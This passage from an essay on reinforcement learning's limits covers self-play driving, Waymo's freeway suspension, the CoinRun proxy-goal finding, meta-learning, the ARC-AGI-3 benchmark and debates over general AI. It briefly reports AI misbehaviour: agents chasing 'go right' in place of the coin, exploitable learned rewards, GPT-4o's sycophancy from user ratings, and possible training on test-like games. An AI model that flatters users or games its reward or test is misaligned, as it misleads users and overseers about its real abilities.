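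Agents trained through self-play may never learn the conventions that human drivers follow. Suppose parked cars leave room for only one vehicle on a hill. Agents that all let the uphill car go first would get the same reward as agents that all let the downhill car go first. Either group would cause trouble in a town where people follow the opposite rule. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies that maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people, and adds a reward for human-like behaviour, derived from a model of recorded driving.

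*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) measured how much a small amount of human driving data helps and how much the number of maps matters. The table gives the rate of collisions that were the agent's fault, in traffic controlled by a formula.

| Maps for self-play | Human driving data | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 42.8% |
| 100 | None | 28.9% |
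| 1,000 | None | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | None | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | None | 3.8% |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 16.8% |
| 100 | 3 hours | 21.8% |

With 100 training maps, adding half an hour of human driving data cut the collision rate by about two fifths, and adding three hours cut it by less. Increasing the number of maps from 100 to 1,000 cut the rate by four fifths without any human data. This supports the idea that trained agents are narrow in large part because their training worlds lack variety, though the collision rate stopped falling beyond 10,000 maps.

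A real car also has to perceive its surroundings. Gigaflow gives its agents the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby vehicles as numbers, but *Pictura* (2026) notes that few sensors on a car could supply such data. It instead draws the simulated scene from the driver's viewpoint as plain boxes, lanes and lines, without realistic appearance. Gervet and colleagues had suggested a similar approach for household robots, simplifying what the camera sees until simulation and reality look alike.

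*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains agents on images, but replaces reinforcement learning with a form of imitation called DAgger. The learner drives, and a teacher supplies the action it should have taken in each situation it encounters. This needs much less practice than learning from rewards, which matters because large networks that process images are slow to train.

These results do not prove that self-play alone can produce a safe car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked only in simulation and say that claims about the physical world must wait. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to adapt the method for eventual use in the Estonian city of Tartu, using different software and several changes to the training. The resulting agents did not match Gigaflow's performance.

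Companies that use self-play on real roads add other safeguards. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving lorries, says its learned policy proposes several paths and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions before the lorry follows one. Like AlphaZero's search, this layer looks ahead, but it has to rely on predictions of what other drivers will do.

### Waymo's record and its freeway suspension

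Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, combines several methods. In 2023 its researchers reported that imitating human drivers worked well in ordinary traffic, and that adding reinforcement learning with simple rewards cut failures in the hardest scenarios by more than a third. In December 2025 the company described a driver, a simulator and a "critic" for detecting poor driving, all built on one large model, along with a separate check on the car's planned path. Waymo's safety record reflects the whole system, so it cannot show how much reinforcement learning contributes.

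*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, Waymo's cars were in 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused injuries and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco.

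On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

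The suspension does not contradict Waymo's good record, because the incidents, which Waymo says caused no collisions or injuries, do not worsen its crash figures. A reward based only on progress and collisions would not penalise such incidents either, because a car that drives through an empty closed lane gets closer to its destination and hits nothing. The reward would need a separate term for closures, and the car would have to recognise a closure from cones, signs or a line of patrol cars.

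Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, gave Sataua two further reasons for caution. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so earlier versions drove many of the miles in its record. Remote staff also help cars that run into trouble, so Reimer calls the service "highly automated" rather than autonomous.

This was Waymo's second freeway suspension of the year. It had paused the service in May after similar incidents, made corrections and gradually resumed it from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. California will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

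## Unfamiliar situations and learning on the spot

Engineers know about the road closures that Waymo's cars kept entering, and can add more of them to a simulator. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) is about events that nobody has thought of. It uses a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. *Risk* is uncertainty with known odds, such as the chance of drawing an ace. *Knightian uncertainty* is uncertainty whose odds nobody can estimate, often because nobody has thought of the possible outcomes. Before the wheel existed, nobody could have estimated the probability of its invention, because describing it well enough to do so would have meant inventing it.

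### A fixed list of environments

When trainers use several environments, the agent's objective is its average return over all of them:

J(π) = Σ_M p(M) · J_M(π)

The total training reward is the sum of p(M) J_M(π) over all environments M, where p(M) is the share of training spent in M and J_M(π) is the policy's expected return there. An environment with p(M) = 0 adds nothing to this total, so a policy can fail there completely without losing any reward. Pong with the opponent's paddle frozen was one such environment.

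Lehman and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning's standard mathematics rules out Knightian uncertainty from the start. It treats the world as unchanging and identical to the one the agent trained in. It also treats episodes as completely separate and makes the agent indifferent to effects far enough in the future. Training an agent hard can then make it more fragile, because it earns reward by relying on these assumptions. They compare this to the mortgage crisis of 2007, when lenders optimised against models in which large numbers of risky borrowers would not default together.

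Lehman and colleagues contrast machine learning with evolution. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels from Europe reached the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks. The mussels had no evolutionary history there, yet they outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes. The researchers thought it "exceedingly ambitious" to expect a driving policy trained only in the United States to work in Britain without further training, although human drivers manage it. They describe evolution as "diversify-and-filter", in which new ways of living keep appearing and those that cannot cope with the next surprise die out. Machine learning mostly uses "anticipate-and-train", in which people collect the problems they expect, train one policy on them and release it.

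The comparison makes evolution look better than it is, because the mussels were picked out afterwards as a success. A rough rule among ecologists is that one introduced species in ten establishes itself, and one in ten of those becomes a pest. Evolution also achieves its robustness by weeding out failures, and a taxi company can't put a thousand driving policies on the road and keep the ones that prove safe. It could test them in a simulator, but then the policies would face only the surprises that the simulator can produce. The driving example has also become less striking. Wayve, a British self-driving company, reported in 2025 that about 500 hours of American driving data had brought its British-trained system to a similar standard in the United States. The system still needed extra training, but only a modest amount.

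Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, arguing that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. It wouldn't help a designer much to follow him and reserve 1 per cent of p(M) for "something else", because that doesn't give a training run an actual environment in which to calculate the return.

A better reply is that an agent need not have practised for an event if it can work out what to do when the event happens. It needs practice at learning, which trainers can provide by varying the environments so much that no fixed routine succeeds in all of them. Lehman and colleagues accept that this approach, called *meta-learning*, meets their criticism in theory, but they argue that it does not in practice, a claim that experiments can test.

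### More levels

The simplest kind of variety is more levels of the same game. In 2019 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates each level, including its layout, appearance and object positions. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game and tested them on levels they had never seen.

Agents trained on a small set of levels scored much better on those levels than on new ones. In some games, closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, adding levels past a certain point also improved the score on the training levels, even though there were more of them to memorise. An agent that has learned something general about the game can use it on every level.

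Cobbe and colleagues also gave some agents their training levels in a fixed order, as most commercial games do. These agents got further and further through the sequence, but tests on levels outside it showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game.

Ten thousand levels still vary only in the ways their generator allows. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the player runs and jumps towards a coin. The coin always sits at the far right of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in every level the generator can make. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, agents often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made this much rarer, but that fix depends on someone noticing that the coin's position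 never varies.

### Practice at learning

DeepMind's XLand, from 2021, varied the games as well as the levels. It is a simulated three-dimensional world of ramps, platforms and coloured objects, with goals such as "be near the purple sphere" or "see your opponent without being seen". A program combined these pieces into about 700,000 games and could check from the state of the world whether a goal was met, so the reward was still computed by rules. The agents received the goal as part of their input. After training, they made some progress on nearly all of the human-designed games held out from training, including hide and seek and capture the flag.

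DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, followed in 2023. It got several attempts at each new task. The world reset between attempts, but the agent kept its memory. The tasks could include hidden rules, such as two specific objects turning into a third when they touch. In that case, the agent had to find out which objects to bring together.

A much smaller invented task shows why this kind of training produces learning. A room has three levers, and only one opens the door. The agent gets five attempts of one pull each and earns a reward of 1 whenever the door opens. The right lever stays the same for all five attempts but changes at random from room to room.

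| Policy | Right lever tried first | Right lever tried second | Right lever tried third | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pulls lever A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Tries each in turn, then repeats what worked | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.00 |

Training over many such rooms favours the second policy, which explores, remembers the result and uses it. If lever A opened every door in training, the first policy would earn 5 every time, and the agent would have no reason to learn to explore. The agent's weights do not change during the five attempts. It stores what it learns about a room in its memory, and training has only taught it how to use that memory.

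On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved over repeated attempts about as fast as human players did. It could do this because DeepMind trained it on tasks drawn from around 10⁴⁰ possibilities, selecting ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that stage.

This partly answers Lehman and colleagues. AdA had never encountered the particular rules it discovered, but it had encountered many others of the same type, in the same world, with the same controls. Nobody tested whether it could adapt to something outside XLand, and an agent with no experience of anything else would probably have struggled.

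### Worlds made by a network

People wrote XLand's generator, so its variety was limited to the parts they included. A learned world model can draw on far more material. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user or an agent can move around in. It generates each frame from the previous ones and the latest action, at 24 frames a second, and keeps the scene consistent for a few minutes. The user can also type in an event, such as a change in the weather, while the scene is running.

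An agent can replay a world generated by Genie 3 as often as its trainers' budget allows. But Genie 3 predicts images rather than running written rules, so it has no record of where the objects are or whether the agent has reached its goal. The reward has to come from another source.

SIMA 2, an agent that Google DeepMind introduced in November 2025, is built on Google's language model Gemini and plays commercial video games from the screen, using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It first learned from recordings of people playing, then practised without such recordings in games it had not seen before. A Gemini model proposed tasks, the agent attempted them, and a learned reward model scored the attempts. DeepMind trained the next version of the agent on that experience, and did some of this in worlds generated by its Genie model.

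In the full version of this loop, neural networks generate the world, the task and the score. This removes the need for hand-written rules but introduces the weaknesses of reward models. For example, if the world model generates a locked door that disappears when the agent walks into it, and the scoring model detects only that the agent is now in the next room, the agent is rewarded for an action that would fail in the real world.

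Another approach is to learn the reward from recordings. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in September 2025, used recorded human play of the building game Minecraft to learn both a world model of the game and to predict when a player had completed a step such as making a pickaxe. The agent then practised entirely inside the world model. Obtaining diamonds takes a sequence of more than 20,000 actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it without practising in the real game, though it succeeded in under 1 per cent of attempts. The reward was available because the recordings came from a game that keeps exact track of what a player is carrying.

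In February 2026 Waymo described a driving simulator, based on Genie 3, that can generate scenes its cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Adding an event to the simulation takes very little effort, but someone still has to think of it first. A generator can also produce events that nobody requested, but these come from patterns in its training data and may not resemble what will happen on a real street.

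### Learning that doesn't stop

All these methods try to prepare the agent before release. In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton questioned that aim with the *big world hypothesis* that, in many problems, the environment is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent can't perceive the whole state of the world, and even if it could, it couldn't store the best action for every state. They don't expect faster computers to solve this, because the world also contains other computers, which get more complex at the same time.

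Under this hypothesis, a fixed policy is always a compromise, and an agent may do better by continually adjusting to whatever part of the world it is in. Suppose a delivery robot alternates between 100 trips in the north of a city and 100 in the south. The left-hand road is faster on 90 per cent of trips in the north and 10 per cent in the south. The robot can remember only one preferred road and can't tell which district it is in. If it never changes its preference, it picks the faster road on half its trips. If it switches after about five bad trips in each district, it picks the faster road on about 86 trips in 100. Continual learning helps even though the city's pattern never changes, because the robot can't remember the whole pattern at once.

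Current neural networks are badly suited to learning on the spot. Learning something new can overwrite what they learned before, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. They can also lose the ability to learn. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, trained a network on thousands of picture-sorting tasks in a row. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler linear model achieves. Occasionally resetting a few little-used units kept the network able to learn.

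An agent that keeps learning after its release still needs a reward. A navigation robot can measure whether it reached its destination, but a chatbot would have to rely on something like the thumbs-up ratings that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Daily learning also changes the agent's policy, so the policy in use is no longer quite the one its developers tested.

Language models avoid part of the problem because they can adapt without changing their weights. Like AdA, they adapt through memory. Their memory is the text of the conversation so far, which can include their own notes and reasoning. Pretraining has given them a much wider range of experience than XLand gave AdA. Until 2026, it was hard to measure how well they could learn something new this way, because most tests either gave instructions or resembled material the models had already read.

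### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, introduced a test for this purpose in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test consists of 135 small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The official prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game and should try to win.

Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has some or all of seven controls: five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't matter. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols such as a key or a green "go" light. They relied instead on ideas that people share from early childhood, for example that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. They also ruled out games that resembled existing video games.

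The games have several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier. Apart from the easy opening levels, a player pressing buttons at random should win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. An agent starting from scratch would hardly ever win these levels, so winning is almost useless as a training signal for it.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it the first time they saw it. The foundation's frequent statement that "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that everyone can solve all of them. The typical attempt took 7.4 minutes. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, half of them for testing commercial models and half for its competition. The private games are harder and use mostly different mechanics.

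### Counting actions

The score depends on how many actions the player needs, compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. If people needed h actions on a level and the agent needed a, the agent's score for that level is

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The foundation sets h to roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished the level, for example the third-lowest of five. The limit of 1.15 comes from the paper's text; the printed formula applies it before squaring, which would allow up to 1.32. An agent scores zero on any level it doesn't finish.

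A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, in which the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent finished. The final result is the average over all games. The method adapts SPL, a measure that rewards navigation agents for taking short routes.

Here is an invented game with five levels.

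| Level | People's actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (capped from 1.56) | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 6.46 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores 43 per cent. The cap of 10/15, or 67 per cent, has no effect here. An agent that finishes four levels out of five can score less than half. Squaring heavily penalises slowness, and an agent that needs ten times as many actions as people gets 1 per cent for the level. An agent can therefore score low because it never understood the game or because it understood it slowly.

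OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for any length of time between moves, and the score includes no penalty for what it learned in pretraining. The score therefore measures how much experience a player needs in the new game, which is just one of the quantities in Chollet's definition of intelligence.

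### A small agent that looked for change

The foundation held a preview contest in July and August 2025, with three public games and three hidden ones. StochasticGoose, a small agent from Tufa Labs, won with a score of 12.58 per cent and completed 18 levels. It was a four-layer convolutional network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the image.

This provides a substitute for the missing reward. A program can compare two pictures in any game without knowing what the game is about, so the agent received a signal after every action, long before it won anything. Actions that change something are more likely to lead to progress than clicks on an empty background. But the agent had no representation of the game's goal. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, both this agent and the runner-up, which scored 6.71 per cent by mapping the states it had visited, explored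 as much as they could and relied on chance to find a winning combination.

StochasticGoose's designers built in the assumption that change is useful, much as OpenAI Five's designers built in their opinions about Dota. In a game where most changes are harmful, the same signal would steer the agent toward harmful actions.

### From half a per cent to a hundred

When the full test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading language models, with 0.5 per cent. This score can't be compared directly with the preview winner's 12.58 per cent, because the games were different.

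Part of the problem was the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a task and controls what information the model receives and keeps. Researchers at Duke University built one that let a model run code to search its record of the game. With this harness, Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent, so the model could read the grid well. On another game it scored 0 with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that results from a harness designed for particular games mainly reflect its designers' skill, and it ran its official tests without one.

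The foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and blamed their scores of under 1 per cent on three recurring reasoning errors, the technology site The Decoder reported in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. OpenAI examined some runs by its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found another cause. The official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the set-up dropped the oldest moves too.

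OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaced the cut-off with *compaction*, in which the model summarises a long record and continues from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

The foundation then began to report two scores. The first comes from its standard set-up, which gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The second comes from a set-up it calls a provider adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction. The table combines the launch scores, figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

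| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | – |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.4% | – |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

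GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. According to ARC Prize, it wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. In effect, it built a small world model of each game in text and used it to plan. MuZero had done something similar with lists of numbers, but only after millions of games.

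### Model or memory

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, emphasises that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", against 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up at maximum effort. Keeping what it had worked out evidently helped Astra more than thinking longer before each move. Constantin also points out that much of the press compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the scores came from different set-ups.

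The headline is overstated, though. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's own test and still scored only 38.3 per cent, on easier games. Scores also rose eightfold between the two models in the standard set-up, which did not favour Astra. Memory made a large difference for both models, but the change of model also had a large effect.

Whether the adapter is fair depends on what the test is for. Chollet told The Decoder that he accepts general settings if a company did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its users, provided that the cost and settings are reported. The adapter meets that standard, since it contains nothing about the games. People also remember why they made their last move, so a model without that memory is at an odd disadvantage. The standard set-up is better for ranking different companies' models because the software is the same.

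Some models did well with more elaborate help. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. This method scored 99 per cent with two Claude models and 95 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are inflated because the games were public and the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting, keeping the better result. Even so, the gain over Sol's 38.3 per cent is very large for a method that left the model's weights unchanged.

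The foundation's competition provides a further check because entrants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won again, with 72.56 per cent. In June it had won an interim prize with a small open language model that, according to ARC Prize (2026), treats each game as a coding problem and plays by writing and running Python. No one won the $700,000 grand prize, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* reserves for a score of 100 per cent.

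*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another high-ranking entry, which scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard with a language model on a single graphics processor. The agent tries a few actions, then records in its own files which rules it has confirmed, which guesses it has ruled out and which scripts are worth reusing. It does not train any weights on the test games. One of the submissions used weights that reinforcement learning had improved beforehand, using recordings of the agent at work. In that version, reward shaped how the agent approaches an unfamiliar game, but the agent learned the game itself by reading and writing.

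The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that a company could generate huge numbers of games similar to those in the test and train on them, which would make the test familiar. The foundation suspects that this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in those tests' puzzles, although the prompt never mentioned the colours. Keeping the new games private and unlike the public ones makes this harder, but practice on enough related tasks can carry over to new ones, as it did for AdA. If the leading models did practise on similar games, their scores would still reflect real adaptation, but over a narrower range than the games appear to test.

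Astra needed fewer actions than people but cost much more. Its best run came to $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, so a person cost around $20 a game at most.

### What remains closed

The games are unfamiliar to the player, but to the people who made them they are as closed as chess.

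| Condition | For the designers | For the agent |
|---|---|---|
| States and moves specified | Yes | It sees the grid and the available controls, but not what they mean |
| Consequences computable | Yes, at 1,000 frames a second or more | It has to find them out by acting |
| Score computable | Yes: a program detects a win and counts actions | It has to infer what winning is, and sees when a level ends |
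| Free replay | Yes | It can undo moves without harm, but extra actions lower its score |

ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests agents in a closed world without the long practice that game-playing AI usually gets. The results are strong evidence that an agent can master a closed world without playing it millions of times. They are also the best answer so far to Lehman and colleagues' doubt about whether learning to adapt works in practice, since the models coped with rules that their developers could not have listed in advance.

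But each game has a definite goal, and its rules stay the same throughout. The designers used a small set of basic ideas and made sure that people could work out every game in about 20 minutes. The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to launch in early 2027, is meant to require new ideas and not just the discovery of existing rules. It is not aimed at the other conditions. A driverless car at an unfamiliar closure has to act while traffic keeps moving, and it can't test a guess by entering the closed lane and then undoing the move.

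## What the limits of reward imply for general intelligence

When KataGo falls for a ring of stones or a car drives into a closed lane, it is easy to slide between three conclusions:

- *This player is narrow.* One trained system fails outside the situations it practised. Tests of that system can establish this.
- *This method is narrow.* Reinforcement learning can't produce general intelligence, whatever the reward and the environment. A narrow player doesn't prove this, because a richer training world might have produced a broader one.
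- *Machines must be narrow.* No computer program can be generally intelligent, however people build it. Even a proof that reinforcement learning is narrow would not establish this, because language models learn most of what they know by predicting text.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines must be narrow, while Silver, Sutton and two colleagues argue that reinforcement learning could be enough for general intelligence.

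### The argument from dialogue

The claim that no machine can score a conversation is one part of a longer argument by Landgrebe and Smith:

1. No mathematical model can capture how people behave in dialogue.
2. Computer programs can only carry out mathematical models, so no program can behave as people do in dialogue.
3. A general AI would have to be able to behave that way.
4. General AI is therefore impossible.

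They support the first premise with the same two objections they raise to learning a reward from recordings: conversations vary too much, and recordings leave out how the speakers understood each other. They also argue that dialogue breaks the assumptions of every known kind of model.

In one of Landgrebe and Smith's examples, Mary's remark in round seven of a conversation reminds Jack of something she said in round three, and that reminds him of an experience she knows nothing about. When he mentions the experience, his answer seems random to Mary, although it makes sense to him. Landgrebe and Smith call such remarks "erratic" and conclude that no formula can relate them to what came before.

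Landgrebe and Smith then review the available models. Differential equations work with only a few variables. Brownian motion, which economists use to model share prices, assumes that each change is independent of the past. Hidden Markov models assume that the next state depends only on the present one. Landgrebe and Smith treat neural networks as a special case of these models, with the same restrictions.

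That last step is a mistake. A language model estimates the probability of each word from all the text before it, and the chain rule of probability gives

p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

This equation is true of every probability distribution over texts, including one in which a remark depends on something said an hour earlier. It doesn't require independence, a bell curve, or a pattern that stays the same over time. Only experiments can show whether a network can learn these probabilities well enough from the text that exists.

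Jack's private memory does set a limit, since nobody could predict his answer from the transcript. But a machine in his place would only have to say something sensible, not what Jack would have said. Landgrebe and Smith's comparison helps show the difference. They liken an erratic remark to the purely random decay of an atomic nucleus, but elsewhere they give radioactive decay over time as an example of what differential equations describe well.

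The third premise is more plausible. Some AI researchers hold that good conversation would be sufficient for general intelligence but not necessary, and define intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments. Landgrebe and Smith object that this definition would count a one-millimetre worm that reproduces in a compost heap as intelligent. They add that even a robot that collects rubbish would need to understand instructions and warnings. That is a good reason to want a machine that understands people, but it would not have to talk exactly like a person with a life history. By Chollet's definition, a machine that quickly learned many new skills could be highly intelligent without talking at all.

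### Machines that pass for people

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machines by whether people could tell them from humans in a typed conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran this test with modern language models and reported the results in March 2025. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. The 284 participants, some of them students and the rest recruited online, played 1,023 games.

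| Machine | Share of games in which judges took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without a character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a character | 21% |

In a Turing test, a machine would score 50 per cent if judges could not tell it from a person. When GPT-4.5 played a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges chose it as the human about three-quarters of the time. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes this as the first time anyone has found models judged human as often as actual people in the test.

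*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that this was a very simple version of the test, in which people do not perform well. But the five-minute limit came from Turing, who predicted that the average judge would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after that long. By that standard, GPT-4.5 passed even without a character, since judges were right in 64 per cent of its games.

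Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tried a longer test in Finnish and expected the machine to fail. Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own instructions for playing a human. In games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, 36 judges each asked a person and the model an average of five questions. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

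The result is imprecise because there were so few judges. Right verdicts exceeded wrong ones by 3 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −30 to +36 points, so Finnish judges in general might be moderately good at telling people from language models. The judges' reasons are more informative. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, and verdicts based on language were wrong more often than right. Judges did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models.

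Landgrebe and Smith would probably accept neither study as a refutation. In 2019 they wrote that Turing's test "is not a useful criterion for AGI" and set their own conditions. The conversation must be spoken, and the machine must see the other person. It must be able to converse for any length of time and do more than answer questions, without the person having to make any special effort. Jones and Bergen's conversations were short and typed. The Finnish ones were longer but consisted entirely of questions and answers. Landgrebe and Smith set these conditions years before either study, so they did not choose them to avoid the results.

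The studies still count against the reasons behind the first premise, because those reasons apply to typed text too. Landgrebe and Smith thought machines would struggle even with "The salmon caught the smelt because it was quick", where you need some knowledge of fish to tell what "it" refers to. Language models now handle such sentences routinely. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the difficulty grows with length, voice and gesture, but that would be a prediction about how far the technology can go, and their argument was supposed to be a mathematical proof.

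### From dialogue to complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2025) still argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that general AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. The publisher describes the second edition as revised and expanded, but says its "core argument remains the same" as in 2022. The book still has a chapter called "Why machines will not master human language".

The book's argument extends beyond dialogue. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) summarizes it as the claim that human intelligence comes from a complex dynamic system, that mathematics can't model such systems in a way that would let a computer emulate them, and that no computer can therefore have human-level intelligence. The weather and the economy are also complex systems in this sense, because small causes can have large effects in them and their patterns change over time.

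Jonathan Simon, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal, reviewed the first edition for Philosophie.ch and found two arguments in it. According to one, people cope with complex systems, but a machine could do so only with adequate models of them, which can't exist. Simon doubts that people cope that well. Their best tools for dealing with hurricanes are computer models, which are only approximate. If approximate models are good enough for coping, machines can use them too, and if they aren't, people can't cope either.

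The other argument is that the brain is a complex system, so no program can emulate it. Simon replies that copying one particular brain is different from building something with the same general abilities. Forecasters can't say to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes do. He accepts that the argument raises a problem for people who hope to upload their own minds to a computer. He also grants that nobody has yet shown that a machine can have human-level intelligence, and his objections only rebut the proof that it's impossible.

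### One reward in a rich world

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, start from the opposite end. Their argument also has four steps:

1. In a rich enough environment, an agent needs many abilities to earn a lot of reward.
2. An agent that earns as much reward as possible there must therefore have those abilities.
3. Agents can learn by trial and error to earn a lot of reward in such environments.
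4. Powerful reinforcement learning agents in rich environments would therefore develop general intelligence.

Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives 1 point for each round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it would have to recognise pebbles, find its way to beaches and understand the tides. It might also persuade people to help, invent machinery or start a pebble-collecting company. Because the reward is simple and all the difficulty comes from the world, they expect many different rewards to lead to similar abilities.

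Silver and colleagues' main example is AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames from a single reward for winning. Earlier Go researchers had treated these as separate problems. The driving experiments also fit the argument, since training on more maps made the agents much better in unfamiliar traffic. But in both cases the agents learned many skills within one game or activity, and Silver and colleagues call the step from there to general intelligence a conjecture.

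The argument's first two steps are close to being true by definition. Silver and colleagues describe a good agent as one that succeeds in maximising reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". If success requires language, then any agent that succeeds has language. The argument depends almost entirely on the third step, for which the paper gives no method and no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. An agent that began with random movements would not start a company by luck, though it might pick up a pebble that way.

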